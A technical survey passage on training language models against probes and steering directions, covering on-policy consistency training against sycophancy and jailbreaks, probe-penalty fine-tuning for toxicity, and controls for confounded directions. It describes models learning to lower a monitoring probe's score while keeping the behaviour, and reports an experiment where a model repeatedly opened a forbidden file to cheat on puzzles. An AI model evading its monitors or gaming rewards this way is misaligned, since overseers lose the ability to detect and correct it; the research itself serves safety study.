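BCT trains on answers that the original model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the student write its own response to the cued prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the model then scores that response as if it were an answer to the clean prompt. The setup resembles the steered teacher in activation-conditioned self-distillation, with a clean prompt in place of the steering vector. For each token yₜ, the training signal is

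δₜ = log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability and p₀ the frozen copy's. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, δₜ is the reverse KL divergence. If the cue makes the student three times as likely as the teacher to write a token, δₜ is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token less likely.

Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with BCT on three models for each task. On average, the models chose a wrong answer suggested by the user 15.4 per cent of the time before training, 11.2 per cent after BCT and 8.1 per cent after on-policy training. The paper's abstract puts the BCT average at 13 per cent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both methods stopped nearly all jailbreaks from a fixed set. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each model. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 12 per cent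 of requests after BCT and 0 per cent after on-policy training. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 4 and 1 per cent. The two methods made gpt-oss-20b about equally robust.

The difference in side effects was clearer. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10 per cent on all three tests of general ability, while the on-policy version kept much more of it. On-policy training takes more computation because the student generates new responses throughout.

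The method can also add behaviour instead of removing a cue's effect. In a third task, the teacher's prompt contained a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers, and the student's prompt didn't. The student learned to give such warnings unprompted, including in subject areas outside the training data. On-policy training outperformed SFT on two of the three models and roughly matched it on the third.

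Han and colleagues did not include ACT or the other activation losses in their comparison. But their method scores the response, so it can train on prompts that share no tokens, where those losses have nothing to match.

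## Training against a probe for toxicity or sycophancy

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a text, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, assigns an activation h the probability

p_probe(h) = σ(w·h + b)

where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and w need not point along the mean difference, as "What a contrastive direction contains" explains. Researchers mostly use probes to monitor models, but a developer can also use a probe's score in fine-tuning to discourage the behaviour it detects.

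### Penalties and preference pairs

In an early attempt to reduce sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a probe on the activations of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. Their new reward was R − λS, where R is the original reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on a poem that the user had said they liked or disliked, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less under the new one. But the language model's weights never changed, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to a probe when a model trains against it.

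Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of training against one. The first adds the probe's output to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + λ·p_probe(h)

Here h is the average activation over the tokens in a training batch. The probe stays frozen, and the gradient of the penalty with respect to h is λp(1 − p)w, where p is the probe's output. The penalty therefore pushes h in the direction opposite to the probe's weight vector w. The push is strongest at p = 0.5 and about 25 times weaker at p = 0.99, so the most clearly toxic activations change slowly.

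The other method is preference training (DPO), with the probe choosing the training pairs. The model writes five responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest probe score becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the response with the highest score becomes the rejected one, y⁻. The loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to a response. The probe's score does not appear in this loss, so no gradient passes through the probe.

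### Reducing toxicity in Gemma 3 1B

Wehner and Fritz used the base version of Gemma 3 1B because the instruction-tuned version rarely wrote anything toxic. They asked it to respond to toxic online comments and labelled its responses with a separate text classifier. They trained each probe on 500 responses, using the average activation at layer 20.

The baseline for preference training used the text classifier instead of the probe to choose the pairs. The SFT baseline was ordinary training on 10,000 toxic comments. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses to 100 new prompts and the AUROC of three kinds of probe after fine-tuning. An AUROC of 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. Held-out probes are trained before fine-tuning but never used in it, and retrained probes are trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

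| Training | Toxic responses (%) | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

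Before training, 22 to 23 per cent of responses were toxic. Preference training reduced toxicity whether the probes or the text classifier scored the responses. The classifier led the probes by only three or four responses, and it had an advantage because it also judged the final responses. SFT on toxic comments made the model more toxic, and the penalty prevented little of the increase. The rate was 38 per cent without the penalty and 35 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance, especially as each result comes from a single training run.

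The weak effect of the SFT penalty isn't surprising, because neither the SFT term nor the penalty rewards a civil response. The SFT term trains the model to predict toxic comments, and the penalty is lowest when the probe scores the activations on those same comments as harmless.

More surprisingly, toxicity was harder to detect after preference training with the text classifier than after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from probe-chosen pairs encourages the model to preserve the features the probe detects. But this doesn't explain the difference well, because both versions train only on pairs of texts and require the model to distinguish more toxic responses from less toxic ones.

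The figure of 0.770 is also suspicious. The held-out probes reached 0.866, and a retrained probe could have learned the same weights, so with enough data it should do at least as well. The retrained probes may have had too few toxic responses to learn from. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found no similar loss in a later experiment on harmful requests, reported in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used a text-based judge to choose preference pairs for two larger models, and the AUROC of the original probes stayed within 0.01 of its starting value.

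### Ensembles of probes

Training against several probes might make it harder for a model to lower the probes' scores without becoming less toxic. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples, and the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Moving an activation against one probe's weights therefore changes another probe's score about a quarter as much on average, if the weight vectors have the same length.

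In preference training, averaging the ten probes' scores raised the AUROC of held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994 but did not reduce toxicity further. In SFT, ten probes were no better than one on either measure.

Wehner and Fritz also compared three ways of combining the ten probes in SFT. Averaged over four penalty weights, 39 per cent of responses were toxic when all ten probes scored every batch, 39 per cent when a random probe scored each batch, and 35 per cent when the probes were rotated in a fixed order. They chose the fixed order for their main experiments. Increasing the penalty weight λ from 1 to 1,000 with it lowered toxicity only from 37 to 34 per cent, possibly because the gradient vanishes as the probe's output approaches zero, whatever the weight.

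Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble is largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain a probe afterwards. That seems reasonable for SFT. The ensemble's advantage was larger for preference training, but telling whether it was real would require a second run.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

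The same can happen with a toxicity probe. In the two-feature example, let a now be toxicity and b swearing, and suppose the probe computes 2a + 1.6b before applying σ. A toxic response with swearing scores 3.6. There are three ways the score could fall:

- The response becomes harmless but still contains swearing, and the score falls to −0.4.
- The response remains toxic but the swearing disappears, and the score falls to 0.4.
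- The response stays the same, but the model now represents toxicity along a direction the probe doesn't read. The score falls to 1.6.

The developer wanted only the first, and the score alone can't identify it. An independent rating of the model's responses can identify it if the rater doesn't mistake swearing for toxicity. To distinguish the other two, the developer can run the trained model on a fixed set of toxic and harmless texts that contain equal amounts of swearing, and test both the original probe and a retrained one.

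| Why the score fell | Rated toxicity of responses | Original probe on matched texts | Retrained probe on matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | Falls | Works | Works |
| Less swearing only | Unchanged | Works | Works |
| Toxicity represented elsewhere | Unchanged | Fails | Works |

Real training can combine these changes, so the results may be less clear-cut. Wehner and Fritz's measurements cover only part of the table. They tested the original and retrained probes, but not on texts matched for swearing or similar features. The same text classifier labelled the probes' training data and rated the final responses, so if it relied partly on swearing, the probes and the toxicity rates would share that error.

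*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that some models trained against probes have learned to lower the probe's score without losing the behaviour. In the same paper, updating the probes throughout training gave much better results, raising Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability.

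### What a retrained probe can and cannot show

The probe used in the loss is a poor measure of the result because training optimised its score. A held-out probe is more independent, but it was also trained on the original model's activations, so both can miss toxicity that the fine-tuned model represents differently. A probe retrained on the fine-tuned model's activations can use any direction at its layer, so it can still find that toxicity.

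Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B by reinforcement learning on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file that the model had been told not to open. With ordinary training, the model soon opened the file every time. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this, whether or not gradients also passed through the probe. The probe's accuracy on a fixed set of earlier attempts fell from 98 to 57 per cent, close to guessing, when gradients passed through it, but stayed at 87 to 90 per cent otherwise. Retrained probes reached 97 to 98 per cent in every version. The original probe's failure was therefore not evidence that the model was still cheating, because the model had almost stopped opening the file.

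These results suggest that keeping gradients out of the probe helps preserve it as a monitor. A developer can go further and compute the score on a frozen copy of the model, so that training can change the text but not how the copy represents it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Their full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer errors initially. The rest came from detecting and correcting claims while the model was running.

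AUROC is also a limited measure for monitoring because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples. If every score falls by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm that goes off above a fixed score could miss most toxic responses. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened in their SFT runs, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

Even an accurate retrained probe doesn't show whether the behaviour has changed. A model may need to recognise toxicity to avoid it, so a probe can detect toxicity well in both safe and unsafe models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a probe can find information the model doesn't use.

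A retrained probe, like the original, can pick up a correlated feature. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a model trained against harmfulness probes answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish. The recipe was harmless, but a newly trained probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe had evidently learned to respond to dangerous topics as well as harmful content.

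A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that an unsuccessful probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a more complex probe might find it. The information might also be available at another layer or token. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that after post-training, probes for a text's authorship still worked well on the text itself, but in four of six model families they did worse at the position where the model forms its answer.

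A retrained probe needs new labels. A text classifier can easily supply them for toxicity, but to label deception, the developer would have to know which of the trained model's answers were deceptive, which is often what the probe was meant to detect.

### Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction

Sycophancy can be difficult to penalise one answer at a time. In a study by Fel and colleagues, preference training made OLMo 3 7B much more sycophantic, even though a judge model detected sycophancy in fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples. Most of the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small, far less sycophantic model. OLMo may have learned this difference from the data as a whole, much as student models in the subliminal learning experiments acquired a preference from numbers.

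Filtering the data or adjusting the reward for individual answers reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of the benefits of preference training. Fel and colleagues had more success penalising the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction v̂. Let s be the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The penalty is the average of ν², where

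ν = (∇s·v̂)(h·v̂)

The first factor measures how much the margin changes when the activation moves along v̂, and the second is the activation's component along v̂. If the component is 2 and the margin rises by 0.4 per unit, ν is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.64. If the margin doesn't respond to v̂, the penalty is zero however large the component is. The model can therefore still represent sycophancy without penalty, as long as that representation doesn't affect the margin between answers.

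This kept sycophancy near its level before preference training while preserving most of the gains on general benchmarks, and it also worked in 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a retrained probe still detected it perfectly.

The direction may still represent more than sycophancy. To measure sycophancy, Fel and colleagues had a user reject the model's answer to a factual question and counted how often the model changed it. A model that ignored every correction would get a perfect score, even when its first answer was wrong. Consistency training had a similarly indiscriminate effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. A test in which the user is sometimes right would show whether the reliance penalty does too.

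## How to test a steering-derived loss

Most of the methods so far leave open whether a direction for some other feature would have worked as well. The table lists nine cases, the controls the researchers used, and the missing controls that would help most to answer this question.

| Case | Source of the target | Form of the loss | Combined with SFT? | Controls used | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
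| Representation tuning (Ackerman) | Honest minus dishonest persona prompts | Cosine to one direction | Yes | Token loss alone, run-time steering, opposite direction | Random direction, honest system prompt, training on full honest answers |
| Steered teacher for reasoning (Lu and colleagues) | Correct responses within a token budget minus all others | Capped KL divergence from the teacher | No, SFT was a rival method | Random, shuffled and reversed directions, separate contrasts for length and correctness | Separate tuning of the control directions, length of the students' responses |
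| Steering vector distillation (Blank and colleagues) | Random, autoencoder and mean-difference vectors | Cross-entropy on the teacher's text | The loss is SFT itself | Random vectors, neutral teacher, removal of the vector | A vector with a known mixture of features |
| KL-then-steer (Stickland and colleagues) | The original model's unsteered predictions | KL divergence while a vector steers the student | No | Steering without the extra training, preference training, system prompts | Random vector of equal length, jailbreak prompts in training |
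| ProCon (Du and colleagues) | The original projection on a refusal direction | Absolute change in the projection | Yes | No penalty, several values of λ, safety data alone in one model | Random direction, refusals of harmless requests |
| Ablation during training (Drake and Eberstadt) | Misaligned minus aligned responses | SFT loss with the direction removed | Yes, without a separate term | Random direction | Repeated runs |
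| Steering away during training (Drake and Eberstadt) | Misaligned minus aligned responses | SFT loss with the vector subtracted | Yes, without a separate term | Random directions, three runs | Ablation on the same data |
| Activation consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | The model's activations on a clean prompt | Squared error | Usually alone, once with SFT | Token-level training | Correct cues, which Gupta and colleagues tested later |
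| Probe penalty (Wehner and Fritz) | Classifier for toxic responses | The probe's output | Yes | No penalty, held-out and retrained probes, several values of λ | Texts matched for swearing, repeated runs |

Four of the nine cases include a random direction, but only Lu and colleagues also trained with a direction for the feature they might have confused with the intended one. Comparing against that direction is a harder test, because most meaningful directions probably have more effect than a random one.

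The tests below start with those that need the least compute, so that a developer can discard a bad vector before training on it. The running example is an honesty direction derived from data in which the honest answers tend to be short.

### Before training

The first safeguard is to balance the extraction data, although *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that some imbalance in topic, style or length can remain. A factorial contrast set includes every combination of the features equally often. Here the combinations are honest and short, honest and long, dishonest and short, and dishonest and long. With h̄ for the average activation in a group, the developer computes

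v_short = h̄(honest, short) − h̄(dishonest, short)

v_long = h̄(honest, long) − h̄(dishonest, long)

v = ½(v_short + v_long)

Each subtraction compares answers of the same length, so length cancels out. If v_short and v_long have a low cosine similarity, the model represents honesty differently in short and long answers, and the average of the two vectors may not suit either kind of answer. The same four groups also give a length direction ℓ, which is the average on short answers minus the average on long ones. Several later tests use ℓ.

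A better extraction method is unlikely to replace this balancing. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is already the best constant shift from negative to positive activations, as measured by squared error. But it is the best shift only for the pairs in the data, so it includes any difference in length between the positive and negative examples.

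Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) show one way to build such a set in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and could set how strongly two concepts were correlated. Linear probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, so even a few answers that contain one feature without the other are valuable.

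A factorial set rules out only the features that the developer crossed, not those nobody thought of, such as a confident tone.

The developer should then extract the direction again from independent data, such as questions on other topics with answers by another writer. If the two directions agree, the first probably didn't depend on one template or a few odd examples. The data have to be independent. When Drake and Eberstadt split the responses behind each of their misalignment directions in half, the halves agreed with a reliability of 0.98, but directions for insecure code from separately trained models had cosine similarities of only 0.75 to 0.84.

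Lower similarity isn't always a reason to reject a vector. Lu and colleagues extracted a second direction from hard mathematics problems, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to their original direction. After training on the same hard problems, students reached 71.0 per cent with the new direction and 70.1 per cent with the original. High similarity doesn't prove that a vector captures the right content either, because every dataset can contain the same confound. For example, lies may be longer than true statements in all of them.

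Steering the original model with the vector on held-out prompts is also a useful test. It rules out a direction that can be used to detect honesty but doesn't influence it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that not every extracted direction reliably changed its intended behaviour. Im and Li test negative strengths as well as positive ones, since subtracting an effective vector should have the opposite effect.

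The same paper measures how steering one behaviour affects each of 67 behaviours, and notes that a side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it. To detect an effect on length, for example, the developer needs prompts that don't specify the answer's length. Even then, steering could raise honesty scores just by shortening answers if the judge prefers short ones. A failed steering test isn't decisive either, because the steered DeepSeek teacher in activation-conditioned self-distillation reasoned poorly on its own but still improved its student.

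*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to split a vector that seems to do several things at once into components. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on many activation differences, treats the directions in its dictionary as candidate components, and steers with each one to see its effect. Because this autoencoder learns from differences, it avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found when they fed a steering vector to an autoencoder trained on whole activations. But Mueller and colleagues found that even features that responded to only one concept often changed several concepts when used for steering, so each component needs its own check for side effects.

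### During training

The most important baseline is a model trained on the token loss alone, with the same answers, trainable weights and number of steps. Comparing against it shows whether the SFT answers produced the whole improvement. The baseline's learning rate needs to be tuned separately, because otherwise one loss may do better only because the chosen rate suits it. The baseline can't show whether the activation term helped because of its direction or because it disturbed the activations.

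The developer should also vary λ. A reasonable starting point is the value at which the two losses have gradients of equal size, with further runs at a tenth of and ten times that value. Testing several values makes it less likely that a null result came from too small a weight, which was a possible explanation for the failure of LDIFS. If honesty rises steadily with λ, the activation term is probably responsible. But answers may get shorter at the same rate, so the developer should plot both honesty and answer length against λ. The developer should choose λ on data that the final test doesn't use.

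Replacing the direction in the loss gives more specific information. The usual replacements are random, shuffled and reversed directions, and the factorial set also makes it possible to use the length direction.

| Direction in the loss | What a clear lead for the real direction rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | Any shift of this size would help | Many meaningful directions would help |
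| Real direction with its coordinates shuffled | Only the sizes of the coordinates matter, not their positions | Many meaningful directions would help |
| Real direction, reversed | Movement either way along this line would help | The line represents length, not honesty |
| Length direction ℓ | Length alone explains the gain | Another correlated feature explains it |

Reversing the direction is informative only if the loss depends on the direction's sign. ProCon's penalty is the same for a direction and its reverse, and ablation removes the same component either way, so a reversed run with either method would repeat the original.

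A random direction can be too weak a control if activations vary little along it, as in Nadaf's ablation experiment. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, also used random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the real one (within 20 per cent). Yang and colleagues randomly split their examples into two groups and took the difference between the group means, which keeps the extraction procedure but removes the concept. The resulting vector will usually be short, so a developer would have to scale it to the length of the real one.

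For a fair comparison, each control direction also needs its own search for the best layer and strength.

### A worked example: honesty and short answers

After training, the most informative test questions are those where the honest answer differs from the briefest one. The developer can find them by comparing how long an honest answer and a lie would have to be.

- "Did you test the code?" has a short honest answer if nobody did, while a convincing lie describes the tests.
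- "Is the office open on Sunday?" takes a word or two either way.
- "What did the committee discuss?" needs a long answer, true or invented.
- "Did the repair go to plan?" can take a paragraph to answer honestly if it didn't, and the lie is "Yes".

The next table gives the percentage of honest answers in each of these four cells, out of 400 questions per cell. Patterns A to E are possible results for a model trained with the combined loss. All the numbers are invented.

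| Result | Honest short, lie long | Both short | Both long | Honest long, lie short | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss only | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Baseline |
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | More honest, whatever the length |
| B | 75 | 60 | 60 | 45 | Prefers short answers, no more honest |
| C | 84 | 72 | 72 | 60 | More honest, and also prefers short answers |
| D | 75 | 75 | 60 | 60 | More honest only when the truth is short |
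| E | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | No effect on honesty |

If most test questions came from the first cell, patterns A, B and D would look equally successful. Questions from the last cell distinguish A from B and D.

Two averages summarise most of the table. Let Δ₁ to Δ₄ be the changes from the baseline in the four cells, from left to right. Then

honesty effect = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄)/4

length effect = (Δ₁ − Δ₄)/2

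Pattern A has an honesty effect of 15 points and no length effect, and B has the reverse. The two effects are equal in C, at 12 points each, and in D, at 7.5 points each. D differs from C in more than size, but this is visible only in the two middle cells, not in the averages. A general gain in honesty combined with a preference for brevity would raise both middle cells equally, as in C, whereas in D only the cell with short answers improves.

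The samples are large enough to distinguish these patterns within one pair of models. In pattern B, the difference between Δ₁ and Δ₄ is 30 points, with a standard error of about 4.8.

In patterns B and C, the developer should balance the extraction data better. In pattern D, the developer could extract v_long separately or add long honest answers to the SFT data. Pattern E could mean that λ was too small or that later layers learned to cancel the change, and the sweep and the activations can help distinguish between these explanations.

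The cells may differ in more than length. Questions with a long honest answer and a short lie often concern something that went wrong, so a model could do badly on them because it avoids admitting mistakes. Comparing each cell with the token-only baseline corrects for how hard the questions are, but not for this avoidance. The developer could add questions whose long honest answer is good news to see whether the pattern changes.

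### Measuring and undoing the learned change

The activation loss measures only whether the activations moved as the loss required. The developer can learn more by measuring the change u = h − h₀ along directions that were not part of the loss, starting with ℓ. If the trained model's activations moved much further along ℓ than the token-only model's did, the trained model probably learned something about length from the activation loss. If they didn't, the trained model may still represent length along another direction or at another layer, where a retrained probe might find it.

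A high probe score can be misleading. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so its accuracy on this control task indicates how much of its ordinary score could come from memorisation. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation than the linear probe's.

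A control task can also target a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a control probe can use only the position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 tests, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. To test an honesty probe, a developer could shuffle the honesty labels among answers of similar length, so that any lead over the control would come from something other than length.

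*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a representation can't contain the information needed to learn random labels. One kind of probe in the paper scored 74 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing similar probes than as an absolute measure. It also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found.

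To test that, the developer can undo the learned change along one direction while the model runs, as Blank and colleagues did with their students:

h̃ = h − (u·v̂)v̂

If restoring the component along v removes the gain in honesty, the change along v contributed to that gain. The same test with the length direction ℓ checks for the confound. If restoring the component along ℓ alone removes the gain, the model was benefiting from shorter answers. When v and ℓ overlap, removing one also removes part of the other, so the developer should use the part of each that is orthogonal to the other.

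If nothing happens, the result is harder to interpret. Jiang gives the example of a model that stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe and the model can both still read the second. In experiments with mostly small models on tasks such as tracking brackets, new probes reached the original accuracy after Jiang removed the old probe's direction.

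Jiang therefore removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the loss of task accuracy with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions eliminated 71 and 89 per cent of task accuracy, while removing random subspaces eliminated less than 3 per cent. If undoing the change along v has no effect, a developer could apply the same procedure to honesty, though even a large drop in honesty would not show that the deleted subspace represents only honesty.

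### Repeated runs

In the ablation experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, the rates of misaligned answers were 4.4 per cent with a random direction and 1.6 per cent with the misalignment direction, from 800 answers each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.044 × 0.956/800 + 0.016 × 0.984/800) ≈ 0.0085

or 0.85 percentage points. The difference of 2.8 points is about 3.3 standard errors, so these two models almost certainly do differ in how often they give misaligned answers.

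But a developer wants to know whether the method would work again, and there was only one training run for each direction. A different random seed would change the order of the data and the initial LoRA matrices. Suppose the misalignment rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference then becomes √(0.85² + 1² + 1²), or 1.65 points, and the difference is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Ten times as many answers from the same two models would raise that figure only to 1.9, while five runs per direction with 800 answers per run would raise it to 3.8.

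The paper's repeated runs suggest that variation of this size is realistic. In the medical-advice experiment, the misalignment rate without steering had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs, and sampling 800 answers accounts for only about 1.5 points of that. Steering away increased the rate by about 25 points, which is convincing despite the variation. A smaller result did not replicate. In the first run, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the activations further from the misalignment direction than fine-tuning on secure code did, by 0.05 in cosine similarity, but over four runs the average gap was 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

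The choice of questions is another source of uncertainty. The 800 answers came from just eight questions, 100 for each, and a different eight might have given a different result. Drake and Eberstadt accounted for this in their comparison of insecure and secure code by resampling whole questions. The difference was 3.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 6.3.

It helps to use the same seeds for every version of the loss and compare the runs in pairs. Using a new random direction each time guards against relying on one that is unusually harmful or helpful. Repeated runs rule out a lucky result, but not a confound in the vector, which would have the same effect in every run.

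### General ability and steering benchmarks

A model that writes worse text can appear safer or more honest, for example when a judge counts nonsense as harmless. The developer therefore needs to test general ability. Steering benchmarks include some such tests, but these benchmarks are designed for vectors added at run time.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

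3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

AxBench's overall steering score is zero if any of its three component scores is zero, so a vector can't score well by inserting the concept into incoherent text. AxBench also measures how well each vector detects the concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
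| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference and the probe had almost the same detection score, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Detection scores would therefore barely help a developer choose between them as training targets. A classifier that only counts words scored close to both, so high detection scores on these data are little evidence that a direction represents more than vocabulary.

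Wu and colleagues' training data introduces other confounds. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept, and the model under test wrote those without it, in response to different instructions. The two groups therefore differ in author and subject as well as in the concept, and a mean difference could contain all three. The detection test adds harder negative examples that use a related word in another sense, but the steering score does not measure whether the model has started to write like GPT-4o mini.

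Yang and colleagues reuse the concepts with better-matched data, in which one model writes both responses in each pair and both answer the same instruction. Their 15 metrics also cover knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias, truthfulness, and how much the result depends on which examples the researcher used. They describe other recent benchmarks as more specialised. SteeringSafety covers nine aspects of safety, CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages, and FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability under changed conditions, but at only one steering strength per method.

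These benchmarks can detect a vector's side effects, but only the ones they test for. As Yang and colleagues describe them, none varies the target concept and a correlated feature independently, as in the honesty example, and none trains a model on the vector. A developer can still run the side-effect tests on the trained model with no vector added. Yang and colleagues compare methods across a range of strengths, and a developer can compare losses across a range of λ in the same way. Two losses are easiest to compare at values of λ that give the same gain in honesty.

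Side effects can also be improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. They attribute this to overlapping concepts in the vector. An unexpected improvement after training is therefore as worth investigating as a decline.
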